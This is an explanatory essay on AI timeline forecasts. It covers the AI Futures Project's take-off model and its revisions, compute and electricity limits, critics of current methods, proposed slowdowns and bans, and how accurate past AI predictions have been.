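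There is now some direct evidence, but it is mixed. Halstead cites early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But in METR's November tests, described earlier, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. If taste on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to open-ended ones, the second stage could last much longer than the forecasting model suggests.

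### Stage three: the feedback

In the model, once AI has taken over all the research, improvements in research taste alone could make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, with no extra chips or coding ability. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find.

With Lifland's median parameters from December, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before, so if the first took six months, five would take about 45 months. In the first model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, and five would have taken about 17 months. But doublings still got faster in 38% of the new simulations. Growing supplies of chips also speed progress, so superintelligence can arrive quickly even without an explosion driven by taste.

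The model then includes two further milestones, TED-AI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), and calculates both from AI's research ability, using a conversion that the group calls very rough. A system might surpass every AI researcher without knowing how to negotiate a treaty or diagnose a rare disease, and the model is based on little evidence about how long it would take to learn.

With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance that ASI would follow an AC within a year and a 43% chance that it would follow within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy. In August, the group added the time needed to train a new AI model before a better algorithm can help, which lowered the forecast probability of very fast take-offs.

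The main inputs rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and doubling time | METR's tests, with judgement about the recent trend |
| Time horizon that corresponds to an AC | Judgement |
| Whether time-horizon doublings get easier | Mostly judgement |
| Current coding uplift | Staff surveys, a METR study and judgement |
| Growth in computing power and staff | Past data and projections |
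| Rate at which research taste improves | Trends in other skills and a few early tests |
| Conversion from research ability to all cognitive work | Judgement |

The later stages of the forecast rely more on judgement. The date of an AC rests partly on measurements of today's coding systems, but nobody has observed an AI that does all its own research. Kokotajlo said in December that he did not trust the model's dates before take-off very much, and that he trusted it even less on take-off itself.

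### Why the medians moved

The table shows how the medians changed. The group's record lists AGI, by which it means TED-AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 |
| | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| | TED-AI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
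| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| | SAR | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Halstead's first forecast, in August 2026, had a median of January 2029 for an Automated Coder. In November, the authors' estimates of the chance that TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so the median is now in 2027 for those above 50% and later for those below it.

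The later dates of December 2025 came mostly from changes to the model. With typical parameters, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings got easier and in September 2028 if they did not. The new one gave December 2031, three to five years later. The group breaks the five-year difference down roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can automate coding | 2 years |
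| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The old model assumed that AI that doubled research effort would permanently double the pace of progress, although ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that overstated how much AI would help early on. 一色 attributed the later dates to shortages of power, data centres and chips, but limits on computing power explain less than half of the delay.

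In April 2026, new evidence moved the dates earlier again. METR had switched to its larger set of tasks, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

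The August changes were smaller. Kokotajlo became more confident because time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an AC, and because events seemed to be following *AI 2027* at about three-quarters of its speed. The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the result of a simple version of the uplift method before he chose his parameters for it.

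Since the August update, every date has assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some members had assumed that nobody would. Some of the change from earlier forecasts may therefore come from this change in what the dates assume.

Over a longer period, the authors' forecasts have moved much further. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the AI Futures Project thinks implies a median of about 2070. By December 2022, his median was 2027. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022 and 2035 in mid-2024. Within a few years, both men went from thinking AGI might arrive around the time today's young workers retire to expecting it early in those workers' careers.

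### What changed in November

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's report to mean that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. The speed-up also came about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had thought benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two.

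Because the result had surprised their model, the authors also tried several simpler ways of estimating when a SAR will arrive:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
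| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, co-author of the Forethought paper on take-off | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives a date of 2027 for a SAR based on the recent pace of progress, without assuming that AI speeds up research any further. A reader could therefore accept that date and still reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. But the date depends on research taste continuing to improve at the recent rate, and taste is much harder to measure than coding skill.

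The other simple methods are less independent than they look in a list of six. Two use Anthropic's own reports of how much AI does or how much it helps, and METR's estimate of the speed-up also comes from Anthropic. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year only if better software can drive an intelligence explosion without more chips, so it can't help us judge whether such an explosion will happen.

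The authors got the February date by keeping the existing model and its parameter ranges but using only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. Most of those simulations already had AI with the research taste of a median human researcher by September. The date moved later when the authors also required a speed-up by a factor of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in the typical simulation that reached 1.7.

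Keeping only the model runs that reach the observed speed-up is risky when fewer than one in 25 do, because those runs have unusual parameters and may match the observation for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for explanations of the model's error but reached no firm conclusions, and they call that analysis highly preliminary.

The measurement could also be wrong. Someone who fully trusts the old model would give a 4% chance that AI's contribution is as large as 1.7. If METR's report is five times as likely when the contribution is that large as when it is not, the chance rises only to about 17%. If the report is fifty times as likely, the chance rises to about 68%. To expect a SAR in 2027 because of the report, the authors must trust METR's estimate far more than their previous model. That may be reasonable, since they never trusted the model completely, but METR would not have been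 surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic of intelligence explosions who wrote that the METR report "is missing too much".

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than only possible.

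All these dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group is campaigning for one, and its *AI 2040* scenario describes a negotiated delay. If a slowdown delayed TED-AI, that would not show the group had misjudged the technology.

### Does titotal's objection still apply?

The most striking flaw that titotal found, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, now matters less. The uplift method requires a finite value for an AC, reached after a finite number of doublings, and November's straight-line estimate does not depend on such a curve.

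When the model uses time horizons, its forecast still depends on whether they grow at a steady or accelerating rate. In December, Kokotajlo found that switching from accelerating to steady growth delayed his forecast for an AC by five years, to 2034, or by about one year if he also used the faster recent doubling time. The broader complaint that the forecast depends heavily on numbers chosen by judgement applies to every version of the model. It is strongest for the stages after an AC, where the authors have the least data.

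Naam makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, naming the group's recent updates among the forecasts that rely on METR's task-length data. His evidence counts most against the time-horizon method and applies less directly to the November update, which is mainly about how fast research is moving inside Anthropic, though METR measured that pace largely with benchmarks too.

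### What the forecasts leave open for 2070

For the retirement question, the late end of each forecast matters more than the median. In August, Lifland gave a 90% chance of an AC by October 2070. That left a 10% chance that AI would not have fully automated even coding by the time today's young workers retire, so his chance of superintelligence by then must have been below 90%. Halstead's 90% date for an AC was January 2050, and Kokotajlo's was April 2030.

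The median can move earlier without much change in the chance of an AC by 2070. Lifland's August forecast gave a 40% chance that an AC would arrive between January 2030 and October 2070. Moving all of that 40% into 2027 would make an AC much more likely in the next few years but leave his chance of one by 2070 unchanged. That chance would rise only if METR's report also made him less worried that AI lacks something essential, or that the group has misunderstood the problem.

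The simulations run past 2050, but the group does not claim to know much about progress that far ahead. Its rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. METR's time-horizon data start in 2019, so by that rule the trend is a reasonable guide until about 2033.

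## What could delay superintelligence beyond 2070?

About 44 years remain before the end of 2070. An obstacle that stopped AI progress for five or ten years would make most forecasts of superintelligence in the 2030s wrong, but it would still leave more than thirty years for superintelligence to arrive before today's young workers retire. To delay it past 2070, an obstacle would have to last for decades or slow progress so much that decades of work achieve little.

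### The same chance every year

Suppose that superintelligence has a fixed chance *p* of arriving in any year, provided it has not arrived already. Then:

P(arrival within *n* years) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If superintelligence has about a 1.6% chance of arriving each year, it is as likely as not to arrive in the 44 years to 2070. At 3% a year, the chance is 74%. The table also shows the effect of an obstacle that makes superintelligence impossible for the first 5, 10 or 20 of those years.

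| Chance each year | No obstacle | 5 years lost | 10 years lost | 20 years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 32% | 29% | 21% |
| 1.6% | 51% | 47% | 42% | 32% |
| 3% | 74% | 70% | 64% | 52% |
| 5% | 90% | 86% | 83% | 71% |

Someone who believes in 3% a year should lower their estimate by only ten percentage points on learning that superintelligence cannot arrive before 2037.

Few people would be sure of a single yearly rate, though, and uncertainty about it lowers the chance of superintelligence by 2070. Take someone who thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.2% or 5%. The low rate gives an 8% chance by 2070 and the high rate gives 90%, so this person's estimate is the average, 49%. Assuming the average yearly rate of 2.6% would instead give 69%.

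### Choosing a rate from history

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, proposed a way to choose a rate without a detailed theory of AI. He applied it to AGI, which he defined as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The method treats the search for AGI as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance (Epoch AI, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, 2022).

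Davidson's method needs four inputs: the date when the trials began, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and a number that sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. If that last number is 1, every year counts as a trial and the first had a chance of 1 in *k*, then after *n* failures the chance of success within the next *m* years is

m ÷ (k − 1 + n + m)

AI became a research field in 1956, and each year without AGI counts as a failure, so there have been 71 failures so far. If the chance of AGI in the first year is set at 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2070 is now 11%. Setting it at 1 in 100 gives 21%. An older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, in effect sets the first-year chance at one half, which gives 38%. But in 1956 that rule would have given a 98% chance of AGI within 50 years, and Davidson found it unsuitable for this question.

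*Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives a central estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, within a range of 5% to 35%. The estimate rests on inputs chosen partly from the record of other technologies.

One reader of the *Grokking* post on LessWrong called the framework useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was or give it a sensible probability. The starting date matters very little, since moving it from 1956 to 1976 leaves the 11% estimate unchanged. The objection is stronger for the first-trial probability, which affects the estimate a great deal, because it is hard to find a technology similar enough to AGI to base that probability on.

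These estimates are also only a starting point, because they leave out nearly everything people have learned from building AI. If the progress of the past few years is ten times as likely in a world where AGI comes by 2070 as in one where it does not, counting that progress as evidence raises the 11% to 54%.

The definition of a trial also affects how many trials occur each year. If a trial is a doubling in the size of the largest training run, fourfold annual growth means two trials a year, and there are no further trials if training runs stop growing.

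### Electricity, chips and money

The inputs to AI are still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

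In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four things that might stop training runs from growing fourfold a year: electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and the delays built into long chains of calculation. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI also expects growth to last until then. It names a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown.

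AI computing cannot keep growing at its current pace for long. Anthropic's spending on computing is running at close to $40 billion a year and rising fourfold annually. At that pace, it would exceed the current output of the world economy, roughly $120 trillion, within about six years. Electricity also limits growth. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, in a forecast reproduced by Longterm Wiki. If a run drew 10 gigawatts that year and the figure doubled annually, a single run in 2039 would need more electricity than the world now generates.

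Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and running finished models each use about a third of AI's electricity. Companies could triple the electricity used for training by moving all of it there, but that is less than one year's growth at the fourfold rate.

Larger projects also take longer to build. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Meta's much larger Hyperion will take four to five years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Suppose a company waits for results from one data centre before it pays for another ten times as large. Its computing power would grow tenfold a year if each data centre took one year to build, but less than twofold a year if each took four.

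So a slowdown in the 2030s is likely unless AI has by then made the economy much larger. The philosopher Toby Ord expects it sooner, and in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that the cost of letting models think for longer is rising extremely fast, and that reinforcement learning improves only skills where a computer can check the answer. His prediction starts in 2027, so the fast progress of 2026 doesn't count against it.

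Ord also told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error, meaning how badly it predicts text, takes a million times as much computing power. If computing power grows fourfold a year, that would take ten years. If budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved, at about 1.4 times a year, it would take 41 years, which is nearly the whole period to 2070. But nobody knows how much further the error has to fall to reach superintelligence. Companies have already halved it once, which took them from systems that could barely write a paragraph to ones that do useful work.

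*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* replies that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Combined with better chips, this gives a tenfold gain every 1.6 years, even if AI spending grows only as fast as the economy. At that rate, the next millionfold gain again takes about ten years.

The reply assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same speed without bigger budgets, but they might not. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in computing. In this model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If budgets froze and chips improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, computing power would grow only about a quarter as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as it does when it quadruples each year, and time horizons would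 take about four times as long to double.

That is enough to matter for 2070. An earlier yardstick for superintelligence was a task that would take 1,000 people ten years. It lies 19 doublings above GPT-6 Astra's working week:

| Doubling time before the slowdown | Doubling time with frozen budgets | Date of the 19th doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16 months | about 2052 |
| 7 months | 29 months | about 2072 |

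The second row is one of the few calculations from measured trends that gives a date after today's young workers retire, but it depends on three conditions all holding. Budgets must stay frozen for more than four decades, although AI that can do months or years of work would presumably attract more money. The slower historical trend must be the right one, and AI must never speed up its own development. Whitfill and his co-authors exclude that speed-up by design, and they may be right to, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could lengthen the take-off. If budgets grew with the economy, at 3% a year, the date would be earlier, at about 2068.

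Progress may also depend heavily on money. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If they are right, progress would slow sharply once spending did.

Training data could run short before chips do. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning has eased the problem in programming and mathematics because it needs no new human writing, but it helps less in work such as diplomacy, where there are few examples to learn from. A data shortage would probably not stop AI progress, but it could leave AI systems brilliant at some subjects and too mediocre at others to count as superintelligence.

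### Do today's methods lead there?

More money and chips will not help if the method is wrong. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that their errors build up. If a model has a chance *e* of going irreparably wrong at each step, its chance of still being right after *n* steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that is 37% after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000.

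The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to mistakes the model never corrects. A programming agent can run its code, see that it fails and try again. The growth in time horizons from minutes to a working week is strong evidence that models now correct many of their own errors, so this argument looks much weaker than it did in 2023.

LeCun's other main argument has held up better. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have through text, and has learned how objects move and what happens when you push them. He wants systems that learn a model of the world from video and use it to plan. Robots are still far behind chatbots, as he would expect, though several definitions of superintelligence do not require physical skills.

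In October 2024, LeCun said that getting his alternative to work would take years, if not a decade, which would mean a delay until around 2035. He is nonetheless often listed among those who think human-level AI is very far away.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data. He thinks they need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols, as in ordinary computer programs. GPT-4 came out a year later, and progress has continued since. Mother Jones describes the best models of 2026 as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, and reports that an Anthropic mathematician claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help.

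Marcus can reply that the best systems now write and run programs while they work, which is close to the combination he recommended. He can also point to METR's November tests, in which models did badly at tasks that need judgement. But if he is right about the combination, companies have already begun to build it. His best-known prediction, a bet with former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, runs only to the end of 2027. Marcus wins unless AI can do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by then. Even if he wins easily, superintelligence could still arrive in the 2030s.

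Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that models, unlike employees, could not keep learning after their training, and that coding agents had been of little use to him on an unusual project. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, but models are still weak at learning on the job. Karpathy's forecast sounded pessimistic in San Francisco, but it would leave about 35 years to get from AGI to superintelligence by 2070.

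None of these three critics has given good reason to expect a wait of more than 44 years. Their arguments would support one if AI needed several new ideas, each of them hard to find. Suppose a missing idea has a 5% chance of turning up each year:

| Ideas still missing | All found by 2070, if researchers need one to start on the next | All found by 2070, if researchers can look for them at the same time |
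|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 65% | 80% |
| 3 | 38% | 72% |

Superintelligence could therefore be delayed beyond 2070 mainly by a series of discoveries that each only reveal the next problem. AI research has had stretches like that, and nobody can rule out another, because benchmark scores don't show that an idea is missing until people have found it. The 5% figure is invented, and it should probably be higher now that far more researchers are looking, with AI to help them.

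### Slow adoption is a different thing

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world about as fast as electricity did. Factories took roughly forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to rebuild their factories around the motors and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, because companies and public bodies change slowly and have good reason to be careful where a mistake could kill someone.

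Most of this concerns what happens after a capable AI exists. If a company has a superintelligence in 2045 and most hospitals still don't use it in 2070, superintelligence has arrived before 2070 even though its economic effects are delayed. Both the date it arrives and the date it is widely used matter to anyone planning a career.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does give one reason superintelligence could arrive later. They argue that AI developers cannot learn everything inside a data centre and must test their systems in the world, where experiments are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public only in 2020, in part of one metropolitan area. If every field of work needed eleven years of such testing, and all could start at about the same time, the delay would be eleven years. It would reach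 44 years only if four rounds of testing had to happen one after another.

They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept. They argue that intelligence does not lie on a single scale on which machines can pass people, and that human ability already includes whatever people can do with tools, including AI. They expect AI to far outperform well-equipped people at few tasks, and they predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. In 2026 AI systems were beating some of the best human forecasters. This is evidence against the prediction but does not settle it, because a trained team using AI might still do better than the AI alone.

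If they are right about tools, the date depends on whether AI is compared with experts who work without AI or with experts who use it. A system could far exceed every unaided expert in 2050 and never far exceed an expert who has the previous year's AI. The AI Futures Project's definition compares AI with the best human professionals, which most naturally means unaided ones. A reader who prefers to compare AI with experts who use it may reasonably think superintelligence will never come, however capable AI becomes.

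### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments could also decide to delay superintelligence. Calls for this multiplied in 2026, but nearly all were for delays far shorter than the 44 years left until 2070.

In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading American AI companies signed a statement asking the United States to help create the means for a coordinated slowdown in case one became necessary. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), a Greek press report, notes that they did not ask for an immediate pause.

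In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed "pacing the frontier" to give safety work time to keep up. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. On 30 November he added proposals for a law, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. If a new generation normally takes six months, a 90-day wait would stretch that to nine, and ten years of progress would take fifteen. Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

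The companies' own pauses have been shorter still. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while continuing smaller research projects, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and said this came at a "real competitive cost". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such ad hoc decisions were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and drawing other companies into the race.

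OpenAI's leaders have since suggested limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which would affect the date more directly. The limits would loosen as safety improves and human abilities grow (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). If governments enforced a strict limit, AI could stay just above human level for as long as the limit lasted. It would not count as ASI during that time because it would not be "much better" than the best humans.

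Only one prominent proposal would clearly last beyond 2070. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

President Trump has taken the opposite position. He told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, although he seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI. These positions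 are little evidence of what either country's policy will be in 2050. Americans will hold eleven more presidential elections before the end of 2070, and a serious accident could change opinion in both countries. A ban passed after such an accident would also have to survive many changes of government.

### What a long ban would need

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's second big scenario, describes how a slowdown might happen. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China declare their computing facilities, halt new training runs and negotiate rules that each can check the other is following. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even in this plan, written by people who very much want a slowdown, superintelligence arrives thirty years before today's young workers retire.

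*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, and that the risk of a secret project would grow the longer the pause lasted. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan's authors believe people can slow superintelligence down but cannot prevent it.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that even the ten-year version is possible. The plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would probably refuse those terms. A deal that kept the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Compliance is also hard to check because, as Anthropic pointed out in June, training an AI is far easier to hide than a missile silo (Channels TV, *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*, 2026).

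At first, a ban might need only the United States and China, which have about 75% and 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). But more countries would have to join as computing became cheaper. If chips kept improving 1.4 times a year, a training run that cost $10 billion at the start of a ban would cost about $12 million after 20 years and less than $4,000 after 44, even without better algorithms. By then the ban would have to bind every government, and probably every university and wealthy hobbyist. Governments could avoid this only by also limiting chips, which would mean holding back much of the computer industry for decades.

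Long restraint has a precedent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and the number of countries with nuclear weapons has risen only to nine. Most people would count that as at least a partial success. But a ban meant to delay superintelligence beyond 2070 would fail completely if even one system were built anywhere before the end of that year.

War could delay AI even if no one agreed to slow it down. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a war there could cut off the supply for several years. But other countries would build factories, and armies would probably want AI more than before. A delay of decades would take something much worse, such as a large nuclear war or a pandemic that wrecked the world economy. If such a catastrophe had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance of one by 2070 would be about 4%, and it would delay superintelligence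 only if it happened first.

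## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The founders of AI research mostly expected human-level machines far too soon. In the past few years, however, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, at least in mathematics and programming. Hardly anyone has a record of forecasting AI over several decades, so we have to judge forecasts for 2070 largely by how well people have done over much shorter periods.

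### The founders' predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music of real aesthetic value. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction.

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources, found that Simon's claim was milder in context. Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and jobs that involve face-to-face contact. He was still badly wrong about what machines could do by 1980.

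Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, kept changing his date:

| Year of prediction | Good's date for a machine of roughly human level or beyond | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | about 1979, with a range from 1972 to 1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | more likely than not by 2000 | up to 35 |
| 1970 | about 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

One of the most famous failed predictions may have been fabricated. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations. But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially" solved within a generation.

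Most researchers of the time were more cautious. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. This is one of the few fifty-year forecasts of AI that we can check. About three in five respondents were too early, but the group as a whole was far closer than Simon.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer in Michie's survey, fifty years, was longer than the median in almost all later surveys. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows that people who make public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. People who think AI is close have more reason to say so in public, and journalists have more reason to quote them.

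### Always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested two old jokes about these forecasts. One is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. The other is that forecasters expect it to arrive just in time to save them from death.

They collected 95 predictions made since 1950 and reduced each to a single date for human-level AI. Of these dates, 34 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, more than in any other period of similar length. The joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive around the time they die had less support, since only 12 of the 55 forecasters they could check gave a date within five years of their own expected death.

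Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. People still repeat this finding, but it came from a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, they had probably misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether the person was an expert. Some people, including Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' backgrounds:

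| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differed, though the samples are small. We can't tell from these differences who is right, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make it their career.

Armstrong and Sotala found a similar pattern among the 15 predictions that had already failed, and suspected that newer predictions suffered from the same biases. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the failures could not include the most cautious forecasts. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date no more than 42 years ahead.

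Their best reason for distrusting experts is slow feedback, and it does not depend on the spreadsheet. People become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts AGI for 2050 may not find out during their career.

### Grading the researchers' milestones

The AI Impacts surveys also ask about smaller achievements, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. In June 2023, Scott Alexander graded 32 of these milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the researchers surveyed in 2016 had given dates that were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, the even split expected of good median forecasts. Only one result fell outside the range they had given for it. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, and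 it had not.

The researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones had arrived by the time Alexander graded their answers, all earlier than the median forecast. For eight of them, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of such an early date. Here are some of the forecasts from both surveys:

| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When AI reached it |
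|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | probably 2026 |

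The 2022 group predicted that AI would reach the poker milestone in five years, although it had already done so three years earlier. An odd question may have confused them, but they also overestimated how long AI would take to do five things that ChatGPT could do when it came out a few months later. They had expected these to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents answer with a length of time that sounds right, such as five years for a moderately hard problem, whatever the current year. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date for a milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. Answering this way would have been fairly accurate in 2016, because many of these milestones really were about five years away.

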